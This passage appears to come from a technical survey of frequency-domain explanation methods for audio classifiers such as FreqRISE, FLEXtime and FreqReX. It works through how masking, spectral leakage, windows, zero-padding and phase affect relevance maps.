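Here ŷ_c(M) is the output for the masked recording. The factor M_{n,k} limits the sum to masks that keep k, and N·E[M_k] is the expected number of such masks.

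In the example above, a mask that keeps each frequency with probability ½ leaves at least one of the two peaks 75% of the time. If the model outputs 1 for "male" and 0 otherwise, each peak scores 1 and every frequency the model doesn't use scores 0.75.

These numbers also show why even an unused frequency doesn't normally score zero. The score averages the whole output, including the part due to other frequencies in the same masks, so an unused frequency gets the average output over all masks. Class probabilities are always positive, so a score averaged from them can't be zero. For AudioMNIST, Brüsch and colleagues used logits, the network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, because logits respond more to changes in the input. Logits can be negative, so a score of zero is possible, but only by coincidence.

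Chance adds some variation to this background level. With 10,000 masks, a frequency is kept 5,000 times on average, give or take about 50. The formula divides by the expected count instead of the actual one, so a frequency kept 50 extra times scores about 1% higher for that reason alone.

Brüsch and colleagues cleaned up the maps by setting every score below a chosen quantile to zero. In a test on synthetic signals, where up to four frequencies determined the class, they kept the top 0.3% of 1,281 bins, or about four. Someone explaining a real model doesn't know how many frequencies matter, and Brüsch and colleagues leave a more rigorous way of choosing the threshold to future work.

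On AudioMNIST, Brüsch and colleagues drew each mask on a coarse grid of 200 points, then interpolated between the points to cover the 4,001 frequency bins. The grid points are about 20 Hz apart, so although the map has a value for every hertz, it can't separate frequencies much closer than 20 Hz. For time-frequency maps they used a 25 by 25 grid, with each cell covering about 160 Hz and 40 milliseconds. Each map took 10,000 masks, so explaining one recording meant running the model 10,000 times. With fewer masks the method still found the relevant frequencies, but it needed the larger number to identify the irrelevant ones. They chose these settings by looking at a few examples and know of no principled way to choose them.

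FreqRISE also doesn't show how the model combines frequencies. If the model in the example needed both peaks instead of either one, each peak would score 0.5 and every unused frequency 0.25. The gap between used and unused frequencies is 0.25 in both cases, so a map coloured from its lowest score to its highest would look the same.

### FLEXtime and bands of frequencies

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, replaced random masks on single frequencies with learned weights on bands. A bank of L filters splits the recording into bands, and each band gets a weight m_l between 0 and 1:

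$$x^M = \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x)$$

In this formula, h_l is the l-th filter and the star stands for convolution, the operation that applies a filter to a signal. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, with the network itself frozen, to minimise

$$-\hat y_c\log \hat y_c^M + \lambda\max\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l - r,\;0\right)$$

where ŷ_c is the model's probability for the class on the original recording and ŷ_c^M is its probability on the weighted one. The logarithm rewards weights that keep the model confident, while the rest of the expression penalises an average weight above r. For spoken digits, Brüsch and colleagues used 128 bands, each about 31 Hz wide, and set r to 0.1. The penalty therefore stops once the weights add up to 12.8, and a band that the model ignores can keep some weight.

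This loss includes only the class being explained, so it is lowest when the model assigns all the probability to that class, even if it was less confident on the original recording. The weights therefore favour frequencies that maximise confidence in the class over frequencies that reproduce the model's original confidence.

Brüsch and colleagues prefer bands to single bins for several reasons. Most natural signals spread their energy over a range of frequencies. A mask on single bins can remove only frequencies on the transform's grid, which for a one-second recording are whole numbers of hertz. Setting bins to zero can also create artefacts. Finally, 128 weights are easier to optimise than 4,001.

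The FLEXtime paper compares FLEXtime, which learns a mask on frequency bands, with FreqMask, a method built for the paper that learns a mask on single frequency bins. When only the top-ranked 10% of frequencies in spoken digits were kept, the average probability of the true class was 0.907 with FLEXtime's ranking and 0.557 with FreqMask's. This supports the choice of bands, but the comparison doesn't isolate that choice, because FreqMask also has a smoothness penalty and fills removed bins with the average magnitude of 21 neighbouring bins instead of silence.

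In one example, a spoken "six", FLEXtime gave weight to high frequencies as well as low ones. Brüsch and colleagues tested the high frequencies more directly by running the model on them alone, and it still recognised the digit. The high frequencies were therefore enough to identify the digit in that recording, although this doesn't show that the model needed them.

FLEXtime has no time axis, which limits its use on sounds that change. Frehr and colleagues extend it with XACT, which learns weights on the coefficients of a short-time Fourier or wavelet transform. XACT penalises abrupt changes along both time and frequency, and can also penalise weight on coefficients with almost no energy. Its loss includes the model's probabilities for all classes, so it is lowest when the masked recording reproduces the original prediction. However, XACT reduces individual coefficients, which FLEXtime avoided.

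### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, look for groups of frequencies that are sufficient or necessary for the model's label. A list of scores doesn't show whether a group is either. Their tool, FreqReX, needs no access to the model's internals. Let Y be the set of all Fourier coefficients of a recording x, and let ℓ be the label the model gives x.

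- A set S is sufficient if a recording made from S alone gets the original label, ℓ(T⁻¹(S)) = ℓ(x), and no smaller part of S does.
- A set is necessary if it gives the original label on its own and removing it from the recording changes the label, ℓ(T⁻¹(Y∖S)) ≠ ℓ(x). Again, no smaller part may do the same.
- A complete set meets both conditions and also reproduces the model's original confidence score.

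Kelly and Chockler use "necessary" in an unusual sense, because their necessary sets must also be sufficient.

The responsibility of a frequency is 1/|S|, where S is the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no sufficient set does. A frequency that can produce the label on its own has responsibility 1, and one that needs three others has responsibility ¼. For the model that detects peaks at 120 and 240 Hz, the methods compare as follows.

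| | Either peak is enough | Both peaks are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when 120 Hz is removed | 0 | 1 |
| FreqRISE score of 120 Hz | 1 | 0.5 |
| FreqRISE score of an unused frequency | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| FreqReX responsibility of 120 Hz | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sufficient sets | {120} and {240} | {120, 240} |
| Necessary set | {120, 240} | {120, 240} |

The sufficient sets distinguish the two rules, but the necessary set is the same for both.

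A thirty-second music clip can have about 240,000 frequencies, too many to test every set of them, so FreqReX approximates. It divides the frequencies into parts, which need not be contiguous, and runs the model on different combinations of these parts. It then subdivides the parts that have some responsibility and tests again. FreqReX repeats the whole process, adding the results to one map, until a new round barely changes the map's shape. It measures this change with the Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another.

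Next, FreqReX ranks the frequencies by responsibility and adds them one by one to an empty set. The frequencies added so far form the sufficient set once they produce the original label, the necessary set once removing them from the recording changes the label, and the complete set once their confidence matches the original to two decimal places. Because adding a frequency can make the original label disappear again, Kelly and Chockler required the label to last for five steps and to reach at least half of the original confidence.

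The resulting sets only approximate the definitions. Each set contains the top frequencies from a single ranking, so it is not minimal if a frequency the classifier doesn't use is mistakenly ranked high enough to be included.

The method also assumes that changing one frequency has no effect on the others. Kelly and Chockler acknowledge that this is false of instruments, whose bodies produce overtones in response to a fundamental. They reply that a program can change one frequency in a digital recording and leave the rest alone. That is true, but a classifier trained on real instruments has learned from fundamentals and overtones that occur together, so its response to an overtone without a fundamental may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary music.

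Kelly and Chockler avoid calling their sets explanations, because the word suggests that people can interpret them. They use the sets to change a model's output, and note that people can also listen to them.

### Does a frequency have a true "absent" value?

All these methods assume that removing a frequency is meaningful. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that frequencies are better suited to removal than pixels or samples.

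1. To measure a feature's importance by removing it, researchers need a value that stands for its absence.
2. Pixels and samples have no such value. Whatever number replaces one, the input still has a number in that position, and this number can affect the model.
3. The Fourier transform writes the input as a sum of orthogonal waves, each with its own magnitude, frequency and phase.
4. Setting a wave's magnitude to zero takes it out of the sum, which then has n − 1 terms instead of n, and leaves the other waves unchanged.
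5. Researchers can therefore remove frequencies without creating artefacts, which makes deletion tests on frequencies reliable.

The mathematics in this argument is correct. Because the waves are orthogonal, removing one lowers the recording's energy by exactly the energy of that wave and changes no other coefficient. For real-valued sound, the two mirrored coefficients must be removed together so that the result stays real-valued. Removing frequencies this way is ordinary filtering, which engineers have done for decades.

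However, the same reasoning applies to audio samples. A recording is also a sum of pulses, each one sample long, and these pulses are orthogonal too. Setting a sample to zero takes one pulse out of the sum and leaves the others unchanged. Zero isn't an arbitrary value either, since samples are zero in silence. And when a program removes a frequency, the model still receives as many numbers as before. The contrast is fairer for pixels, because a black pixel is as much a part of a picture as a white one.

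Zeroing a sample in a loud passage is a poor way to remove it because the gap can sound like a click. This objection concerns the sound that the model receives, and removing a frequency can fail in the same way. Take a one-second clip with a tone of amplitude A and a whole-number frequency f in the first half, and silence in the second. Let s(t) be 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. Then

$$x(t) = \frac{A}{2}\cos(2\pi ft) + \frac{A}{2}\,s(t)\cos(2\pi ft)$$

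The two terms add up to the full tone in the first half and cancel in the second half. The term without s(t) is a steady wave that lasts the whole second, and the transform stores exactly this wave in bin f. The other term contributes nothing to that bin because its two halves cancel there.

Setting bin f to zero therefore leaves only the term with s(t). The tone in the first half drops to amplitude A/2, and the second half, which was silent, now contains an inverted tone of the same amplitude. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude times the duration, so halving the amplitude and doubling the duration leaves half the energy, in neighbouring bins that the tone had leaked into. Setting the bins 1 Hz above and below to zero as well removes about 91% of the original energy in total, but bursts of amplitude A/2 remain at the start, middle and end of the clip.

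Setting bin f to zero removes it exactly from the transform, but the model now receives a tone in the second half of the signal, which was silent. Its training data may contain nothing similar. If the model's output changes, the cause could be this new tone or the weaker tone in the first half. This matters for AudioMNIST because its recordings are padded with silence.

Brüsch and colleagues show the effect in a real recording of a man saying "one", which has a strong harmonic between 124 and 130 Hz. When they set all bins outside this band to zero, artefacts appeared, mainly in the first 2,800 samples (0.35 seconds). A conventional band filter, the type used in FLEXtime, did not produce them. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) makes the more general point that small changes to a few bins can produce large spikes in the time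 domain.

Short filters reduce the problem but are less selective. The filters that Brüsch and colleagues used for digits are 501 samples long, so they can't spread a sound by more than 63 milliseconds. In the half-silent clip, such a filter would leave almost all of the second half silent. But a filter of this length can't separate frequencies much less than 16 Hz apart, so it would also weaken other sounds near the tone's frequency.

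The argument from orthogonality is weaker still for short-time transforms with overlapping frames, because their components are not orthogonal. In the time-frequency version of FreqRISE, frames of 455 samples start every 35 samples, so most samples belong to 13 frames. If a mask removes a frequency from only some of these frames, the others still contain it, and rebuilding the recording from all the frames brings part of it back.

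### How unnatural is a filtered recording?

Defenders of frequency removal can reply that every removal method produces unusual inputs, so theirs should be judged against the alternatives. Kelly and Chockler argue that removal gives audio a natural neutral value, and that filtered sounds are less likely than partly covered images to fall outside a model's training distribution. This is plausible because sounds add together. A recording without one of its sounds could have occurred naturally, unlike a photograph with a grey square over a dog's head. Telephones and cheap loudspeakers also remove frequencies, and many training sets probably include recordings affected by them.

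The half-silent clip is also a hard case. Setting a frequency bin to zero cleanly removes a steady hum at that frequency if the hum completes a whole number of cycles in the recording. *Family Matters* (2025), a study of image models, describes the ripples from zeroed frequencies as mild, and as small when masks remove no more than 20% of the frequencies.

The reply is convincing for light filtering, but these methods often filter heavily. FreqRISE removes about half the spectrum in every mask. FreqReX starts with no frequencies, so many of the sounds it tests lack nearly all of theirs. Kelly and Chockler argue that such sounds are less unnatural than images with parts covered, but they do not measure this. They also report that combinations of their sufficient sets do not sound like music.

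In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested whether any replacement for removed parts of a spectrogram is neutral. They replaced parts of the spectrograms of 1,100 clips with zeros, with each frequency's average magnitude, or with noise, and ran three classifiers, each with 527 sound classes. When zeros replaced the whole spectrogram, two classifiers gave "Silence" as their top class, with confidences of 0.61 and 0.33, and the third gave "Music", with 0.19. Average magnitudes often led to classes such as "Mains hum", and noise led to "White noise" or "Static". The "Silence" predictions are correct for an empty recording, but they show that a model can treat zeros as content.

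García-Peguinho and colleagues then masked only part of each spectrogram and tracked all 527 outputs. They reasoned that if masking only weakened the evidence in the recording, the outputs should move along a straight line between their values for the original clip and for the fully masked one. Between 41% and 77% of the movement was off this line. Methods that follow a single class, such as FreqRISE, can't detect such movement.

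Not all movement off the line is an artefact. If a clip contains a dog and rain, hiding the rain should lower the output for rain but not for the dog, which also moves the outputs off the line. Comparing two of the classifiers that have the same architecture and training data isolates the effect of the replacement better. Only one of them was trained with SpecAugment, which blanks out random strips of time and frequency. With zeros as the replacement, off-line movement varied about half as much within a clip for this classifier as for the other (7.5 against 14.6). With the other two replacements, SpecAugment made little difference.

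This suggests that much of the instability arose because the classifier had not been trained on spectrograms with blanked regions, and that such training can reduce it. The evidence applies most directly to time-frequency masks, because García-Peguinho and colleagues masked blocks of a spectrogram and passed the result to the classifier without converting it back to sound. For a model trained without such masks, researchers can rank the frequencies twice, once by setting bins to zero and once with band filters. The two methods create different artefacts, so a frequency that ranks high in both is less likely to do so because of an artefact.

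## How windows, padding and clip length change the result

The Fourier transform compares a recording with waves that complete a whole number of cycles over its length. Shortening the recording, fading its edges or adding silence changes the coefficients, and relevance scores depend on those coefficients. Two people can therefore use the same method to explain the same prediction and get different maps because one used longer frames or a different window.

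### Tones that fall between bins

In a one-second AudioMNIST recording, with its bins 1 Hz apart, a steady 200 Hz tone that fills the clip completes exactly 200 cycles and puts all its energy in bin 200 and its mirror image. A 200.5 Hz tone completes 200 and a half cycles, so it matches none of the transform's waves. If ν is the number of cycles a tone completes in the clip, the share of its energy in bin k is approximately

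$$s_k = \left(\frac{\sin \pi(\nu-k)}{\pi(\nu-k)}\right)^2$$

For the 200.5 Hz tone, bins 200 and 201 each contain 40.5% of the energy, bins 199 and 202 each contain 4.5%, and the remaining 10% is spread over all the others. Collecting 99% of the energy takes about 40 bins. Deleting bin 200 therefore removes less than half of the tone's energy.

*On the Use of Windows for Harmonic Analysis* (Harris, 1978) traces this leakage to the finite length of the recording. The transform treats the clip as one period of a signal that repeats forever. After 200.5 cycles, the end of the clip does not join smoothly with its beginning, and representing the resulting jump takes many frequencies. *Poolformer* (Gallo Fernández, 2025) illustrates the effect with a sine wave that completes either five cycles or five and a half. The spectrum has a single clean peak in the first case and spreads well beyond bins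 5 and 6 in the second.

This explanation also suggests that excerpts cut from the middle of a song, like those in GTZAN, suffer most, because they usually start and stop abruptly. A spoken digit that fades into silence at both ends leaves no jump where the repeats meet. Its energy still covers many bins because the sound is brief and its pitch changes.

Leakage also affects relevance scores. If a linear model's weights form a 200.5 Hz wave and its input is the same wave, relevance spreads across the frequency bins in the same proportions as the energy. The map therefore shows two equal peaks with smaller values on either side, even though the model responds to only one frequency.

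The map can also show relevance when the sound has no effect on the output. Suppose the model's weights form a 201.5 Hz wave instead, and both waves start at their peaks. The weighted sum over one second is then zero, and so is the output. But on a scale where a perfect match would give an output of 1, bin 201 gets −0.41, bins 200 and 202 get +0.14 each, and the bins further out get smaller positive scores. All the scores add up to zero. The 21 bins centred on 201 add up to −0.02, so summing scores over a band of frequencies removes nearly all of this pattern.

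A short rectangular window makes Fourier coefficients correlate with one another, and methods that process each bin separately ignore that correlation. *Causal Spatio-Temporal Sound Field Reconstruction* (Sundström, Tronarp and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reconstructing sound from microphone recordings. Because neighbouring bins are not independent evidence, two adjacent peaks may not be two separate findings.

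### Rectangular and Hann windows

Analysing a stretch of sound as it stands gives every sample in it the same weight, which amounts to using a rectangular window. The Hann window instead rises smoothly from zero to one and falls back again:

$$w_n = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi n}{L}\right)$$

The jump disappears because both ends of the stretch now fade to zero. The spectrum of a windowed tone has a central peak, the main lobe, with smaller side lobes around it. According to DSPRelated's *Spectrum Analysis Windows*, the Hann window has much lower side lobes than the rectangular window, but its main lobe is twice as wide.

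| | Rectangular | Hann |
|---|---|---|
| Width of main lobe | 2 bins | 4 bins |
| First side lobe, relative to the peak | −13 dB (about 1/20 of the power) | −31 dB (about 1/1,300) |
| Fall in side lobes each time the distance doubles | 6 dB | 18 dB |

For the two tones in the one-second clip, the formulas give the following shares of energy.

| Tone and window | Bin 199 | Bin 200 | Bin 201 | Bin 202 | All others |
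|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz, rectangular | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 Hz, Hann | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 200.5 Hz, rectangular | 4.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 200.5 Hz, Hann | 1.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The Hann window spreads the energy of even a tone that fits its bin perfectly, but almost none of it goes further than two bins. This matters most when a loud sound is near a faint one in frequency. A bin 10.5 Hz away from a loud tone receives about 0.09% of the tone's energy with a rectangular window, but only about 0.000005% with a Hann window. A hum with 0.0001% of the tone's energy would be hidden by leakage with the rectangular window but stand out clearly with the Hann window.

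Two sounds typically have to be a few bins apart, rather than one, before they can be separated, and the exact distance depends on the window and on their relative strength (Heinzel, Rüdiger and Schilling, 2002, *Spectrum and spectral density estimation by the Discrete Fourier transform (DFT)*). A longer recording helps only partly, because a longer window narrows the main lobe but leaves the height of the side lobes unchanged (Smith, *Rectangular Window*).

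Clip length also changes which sounds stand out. Suppose a speaker's fundamental drifts between 115 and 125 Hz while an electrical hum stays at exactly 50 Hz. The voice covers about 10 bins in a one-second clip and about 300 in a thirty-second clip, while the hum occupies one bin in both. If the classifier relies equally on the voice and the hum, the hum's bin has about 10 times the relevance of a typical voice bin in the short clip and about 300 times in the long one. Someone ranking single bins would conclude that the hum matters far more. Summing relevance over bands of a fixed width in hertz avoids this if the bands are wide enough to contain the drift.

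### What zero-padding adds

Many classifiers need fixed-length inputs, so programs pad short recordings with silence. Padding puts the frequency bins closer together without improving resolution. Suppose a spoken digit lasts half a second, or 4,000 samples. Its Fourier transform has bins 2 Hz apart. After padding to 8,000 samples, the bins are 1 Hz apart. The even-numbered bins hold the same values as before, apart from scaling, because the added zeros contribute nothing to the sums. The odd-numbered bins are interpolated from the even ones, so they add no information.

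The duration of the sound itself limits the resolution. A tone that lasts half a second has a main lobe 4 Hz wide, with or without padding. A 40-millisecond burst of noise in a consonant can't show detail much finer than 25 Hz, although the padded map has a separate score for every hertz. Padding can also make a simple sound look more complicated. Without padding, a half-second tone at 200 Hz occupies a single bin. In the padded transform, the 200 Hz bin holds 50% of the energy, the 199 and 201 Hz bins hold about 20% each, and the rest is spread over bins further out.

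### Why methods disagree on padded clips

Padding also affects DFT-LRP and gradient times input differently, even for a linear model, because DFT-LRP leaves out the weights on padded samples and gradient times input includes them. This follows from their formulas and is not an experimental finding. Both methods fit the short formula given earlier, in which the relevance of bin k is Re(y_k C̄_k) and C_k is the Fourier transform of a sequence c. For gradient times input, c_n is the slope of the output with respect to sample n, which for a linear model is the weight w_n, even where the sample is zero. For DFT-LRP, c_n is the sample's relevance divided by its value. This ratio is also w_n for a nonzero sample, but for a padded sample it is 0/0, which Vielhaben and colleagues define as 0.

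Take the recording (3, 1, 0, 0), whose last two samples are padding, and a linear model with weights (1, 1, 1, −1). The output is 4, and it would be 4 whatever the last two weights were. With the factor 1/√N = ½, the Fourier coefficients of the recording are 2, 1.5 − 0.5i, 1 and 1.5 + 0.5i. The sequence c is (1, 1, 1, −1) for gradient times input and (1, 1, 0, 0) for DFT-LRP, which leads to these scores:

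| | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| DFT-LRP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Integrated gradients with silence as the baseline again matches gradient times input. The totals agree in general. If V_k is the transform of the weights on the padded samples alone, the two methods differ by Re(y_k V̄_k) in bin k. These differences sum to zero because those weights multiply only zeros. Padding can therefore move relevance between frequencies without changing the total.

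Deleting bin 2 changes the recording to (2.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5) and lowers the output from 4 to 3, as gradient times input predicts. The changes to the first two samples cancel out, so the entire fall comes from sound that the deletion adds to the padding, the same side effect as in the half-silent clip. DFT-LRP's score of zero for bin 2 correctly describes the original sound but not the effect of deleting the bin. In this example, a deletion test on padded clips would therefore favour gradient times input for a reason that has little to do with the recorded sound.

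The convention for 0/0 also makes DFT-LRP sensitive to inaudible details. Suppose the padding held very faint noise instead of exact zeros, but the noise was still larger than the small constant that programs add to the denominator. The ratio on those samples would be w_n again, and DFT-LRP would give nearly the same scores as gradient times input, while the classifier's output would barely change. A recording that ends in a quiet room and one that ends in digital silence can therefore have noticeably different maps even though they sound alike.

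In a deep network the two methods usually differ for other reasons too, so the derivation doesn't show how much of the disagreement on AudioMNIST comes from padding. An experimenter could test this by replacing the zeros with faint noise and recomputing the maps. Vielhaben and colleagues found identical localisation scores for the methods on synthetic signals that had no padding.

### What short frames cost

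A short-time Fourier transform has these effects in every frame. In a frame of 455 samples, with bins 17.6 Hz apart, the main lobe is about 35 Hz wide for a rectangular window and 70 Hz for a Hann window. The cited ranges for male and female fundamentals are 10 Hz apart, so a map with these frames can't show whether a classifier's boundary is at 155 or 165 Hz. It can still separate the harmonics of a 120 Hz voice, which are 120 Hz apart. Frames of 10 milliseconds can't separate them, because their bins are 100 Hz apart and a Hann main lobe covers 400 Hz. The harmonics merge, and the relevance follows the broad shape of the spectrum instead of the pitch.

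Vielhaben and colleagues measured the cost of short frames on synthetic signals for which they knew the right answer. Each signal had N = 2,560 samples and mixed sinusoids that completed fewer than 60 whole cycles over its length, plus noise. A small network learned to detect which of four frequencies were present: 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per signal. The score was the share of all positive relevance that fell on the frequencies belonging to the label:

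$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{k\in k^*} R_k}{\sum_{k:\,R_k>0} R_k}$$

Here k* is the set of those frequencies. The frames were rectangular and did not overlap. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all had the same average scores over 1,000 test signals. Each position in the table is the frequency divided by the frame's bin spacing.

| Length analysed | Main lobe, in cycles per signal | Positions of 5, 16, 32 and 53 among the frame's own bins | λ, little noise | λ, strong noise |
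|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (full transform) | 2 | 5, 16, 32, 53 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| N/2 | 4 | 2.5, 8, 16, 26.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| N/4 | 8 | 1.25, 4, 8, 13.25 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| N/10 | 20 | 0.5, 1.6, 3.2, 5.3 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The sinusoids were steady from start to finish, so shorter frames lost frequency resolution and gained nothing from finer time resolution. In the shortest frames, all four frequencies fall between bins, but this misalignment doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low score. If it were, frames of N/4 samples would score higher than frames of N/2 samples, but they scored lower (0.67 against 0.80). Two of the frequencies are a quarter of a bin off in the N/4 frames and half a bin off, the worst possible position, in the N/2 frames. The other two fall on bins in both cases.

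Vielhaben and colleagues probably padded each frame to the full length N, which would put all four frequencies on the grid. In their experiment on spoken digits, they count N/2 frequencies per frame whatever the frame's length. Plain gradients also scored 0.51 at every frame length in the low-noise test, which suggests padding too. The width of the main lobe therefore better explains the drop. In a frame of N/10 samples, a sinusoid at 16 cycles spreads from 6 to 26 and overlaps every other sinusoid in that range, including ones that the network ignores. Padding the frame adds a grid point at 16 but can't remove the overlap.

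The lower score with strong noise, 0.80 on the full transform, has a different cause. The methods had scattered a small part of the relevance over frequencies above 60 cycles, where the signals contained only noise. The gap disappeared when Vielhaben and colleagues left those frequencies out.

For spoken digits, Vielhaben and colleagues used rectangular frames of 800 samples and measured the entropy of each kind of relevance map, which rises as relevance spreads over more cells. For LRP, the entropy was 6.00 for frequency maps, 6.69 for time maps and 7.26 for time-frequency maps. The time-frequency maps had higher entropy than the time maps even though the time-frequency maps had distinct peaks and the time maps looked almost uniform. The researchers suspect that this is due to fringes caused by the window's sharp edges, but the number of cells could also explain it. Even without fringes,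 dividing a frequency map equally among ten frames would raise its entropy by ln 10, from 6.00 to about 8.3, which is well above the time maps' 6.69.

### Should frames overlap?

Hann windows would reduce the heavy leakage from rectangular windows, but they normally need overlapping frames. With overlap, the relevance in a column of the map no longer adds up to the relevance of the samples in that stretch of time. Vielhaben and colleagues chose rectangular frames to keep these totals equal. The total over the whole map is the same with or without overlap.

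Hann frames placed end to end give almost no weight to the samples near the joins. Harris warns that this kind of analysis can miss a short tone near a boundary, which is why analysts almost always overlap frames by 50 or 75%. In exact arithmetic, end-to-end Hann frames would still conserve relevance column by column as long as no weight is exactly zero, because each sample belongs to one frame and passes all its relevance to that frame. Editing the coefficients causes a problem, however. In one common version of a 455-sample Hann window, the outermost weight is about 1/21,000, and the inverse transform divides by it. An unedited frame comes back intact, but if someone zeroes a coefficient, the inverse multiplies the resulting change at the frame's edge by about 21,000.

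Researchers therefore have to choose between rectangular frames without overlap, which show clearly when the relevant samples occurred but smear their frequencies, and overlapping Hann frames, which confine leakage to nearby bins but spread each sample's relevance over several columns. With a 50% overlap, the relevance of a single click divides between two columns. With frames of 455 samples that start every 35 samples, it divides among 13 columns, whose start times span about 50 milliseconds.

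The choice of window and overlap complicates the comparison between FreqRISE and the other methods. Brüsch and colleagues computed time-frequency maps for FreqRISE with Hann frames of 455 samples and an overlap of 420 samples. For LRP and integrated gradients, they used rectangular frames of the same length without overlap, citing relevance conservation. However, only the column-by-column match requires such frames, and a deletion test that ranks individual cells doesn't depend on that match.

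The comparison varies both the transform and the explanation method. In the deletion test on spoken digits, where lower scores are better, FreqRISE scored 0.076 against the best rival's 0.127 with these unequal frames. Its lead was much smaller with the plain Fourier transform, which all the methods shared (0.119 against 0.128). The frames may account for part of the larger lead, but they didn't give FreqRISE a decisive advantage on every task, because it came last on the speaker's sex with the same settings. Running all three methods on both kinds of frame would separate the effect of the frames from that of the method.

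### Edited spectrograms that match no sound

Overlap also affects any method that edits a spectrogram. With frames of 455 samples starting every 35, the transform produces about 13 numbers for every sample in the recording, and most ways of choosing those numbers do not correspond to any recording. Balušík and Rajmic (2026), in *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior*, call a spectrogram consistent if it is the short-time transform of some signal. Every signal has one consistent spectrogram, but the inverse transform can also produce the same signal from many inconsistent ones.

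Setting cells of a spectrogram to zero usually makes it inconsistent, meaning that the inverse transform still returns a sound, but that sound has a different spectrogram from the edited one. Balušík and Rajmic show this with frames of 2,048 samples that start every 512 samples. When they silenced 2,048 samples of a recording, seven columns of its spectrogram changed, but only one became exactly zero. When they zeroed four columns instead, the resulting sound had no clean gap, because sound from the neighbouring frames extended into it and faded out gradually.

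The window weights determine how much the sound changes when a frame's coefficients are zeroed. Suppose a steady tone fills the recording, and a program zeroes the tone's coefficients in one of the frames used in FreqRISE. If the inverse transform adds up the frames and divides by the sum of the window weights, as in the short-time formula for DFT-LRP, the tone's amplitude falls by only about 15% at the centre of that frame. Zeroing nine consecutive frames, roughly the width of one cell in FreqRISE's mask grid, lowers it by about 96% at the centre of the block but only 58% at the centre of the first or last frame. The map therefore shows a block with sharp edges, although the classifier received a tone that faded out and back in.

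Rectangular frames without overlap avoid this problem if each frame is transformed separately and without padding. The spectrogram then has exactly as many independent numbers as the signal has samples, and every edited spectrogram corresponds to a real signal, provided the edits treat mirrored coefficients alike. Padding the frames makes the spectrogram redundant again. If Vielhaben and colleagues did pad their 800-sample frames to 8,000 samples, zeroing one coefficient would add sound outside the original 800 samples, unless their program then discarded it.

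Researchers who mask a spectrogram and convert it back to sound can check the result by computing the sound's short-time Fourier transform and comparing it with the masked spectrogram. If energy has returned to cells that the mask removed, the model's response to the sound doesn't show how it would respond without those cells.

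## What phase carries and how attributions treat it

Because the Fourier transform of a whole recording keeps timing in the phases, two recordings can have identical magnitude spectra and sound nothing alike.

Take one second of sound at 8,000 samples per second in which the first sample is 1 and all the others are zero. It sounds like a click, and all its Fourier coefficients have the same magnitude, 1/√8,000. Now keep these magnitudes but give each bin k from 0 to 4,000 the phase

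$$\varphi_k = -\frac{2\pi k^2}{8000}$$

and give its mirror image the opposite phase. This delays each frequency in proportion to its pitch, so 200 Hz arrives after 50 milliseconds and 2,000 Hz after half a second. The result is a sweep, a whistle that rises from 0 to 4,000 Hz over the second. Its amplitude is only about 1/63 of the click's because the same energy now lasts the whole second.

A word played backwards is another example. Reversing a recording flips the sign of every phase, apart from a shift of one sample, and leaves every magnitude unchanged.

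A model can easily separate these pairs. Suppose a linear classifier has two outputs, one with the click as its weights and the other with the sweep. Each output is 1 for its own sound and about 0.01 for the other. When gradient times input is applied to the "click" output for the click and the "sweep" output for the sweep, all 8,000 bins score 1/8,000 in both cases, so the two charts are identical even though the classifier relied entirely on timing. A classifier built the same way for a word and its reversal also gives two identical charts, in which each bin's score is its squared magnitude. A short-time Fourier transform would show the difference, with the click as a vertical line and the sweep as a diagonal one.

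### What listeners lose without phase

In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) took the Fourier transform of a whole spoken sentence and rebuilt the sentence from either its phases or its magnitudes. Listeners could understand the version that kept the original phases and set all magnitudes to one, but not the version that kept the original magnitudes and set all phases to zero. When Oppenheim and Lim combined the phases of one sentence with the magnitudes of another, the result resembled the sentence that had supplied the phases. One of their explanations is that phase preserves the location of events, since moving a signal in time changes only its phases.

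These were informal listening tests on long stretches of speech. The usual view was that phase is relatively unimportant to listeners in short frames, although it carries most of the intelligibility in a long stretch (Milios and Oppenheim, 1983).

In *Usefulness of Phase Spectrum in Human Speech Perception*, Paliwal and Alsteris (2003) tested both claims by asking 12 listeners to identify which of 16 consonants they heard in a short carrier sentence. The magnitude-only versions had their phases replaced with random ones, and the phase-only versions had all magnitudes set to one. Guessing would give about 6% correct. The Hamming window in the table tapers towards its edges much like the Hann window.

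| Frame length and window | Original speech | Magnitudes only | Phases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ms, Hamming | 88.8% | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 32 ms, rectangular | 88.8% | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| 1,024 ms, Hamming | 90.9% | 14.1% | 88.0% |
| 1,024 ms, rectangular | 90.9% | 13.3% | 89.3% |

The results for long frames agree with Oppenheim and Lim. The results for short frames revise the usual view, because with a rectangular window, speech reconstructed from phase alone was as intelligible as speech reconstructed from magnitude alone. *Phase-Aware Deep Speech Enhancement* (Peer and Gerkmann, 2022) summarises earlier experiments in which phase became more important and magnitude less important for still shorter frames.

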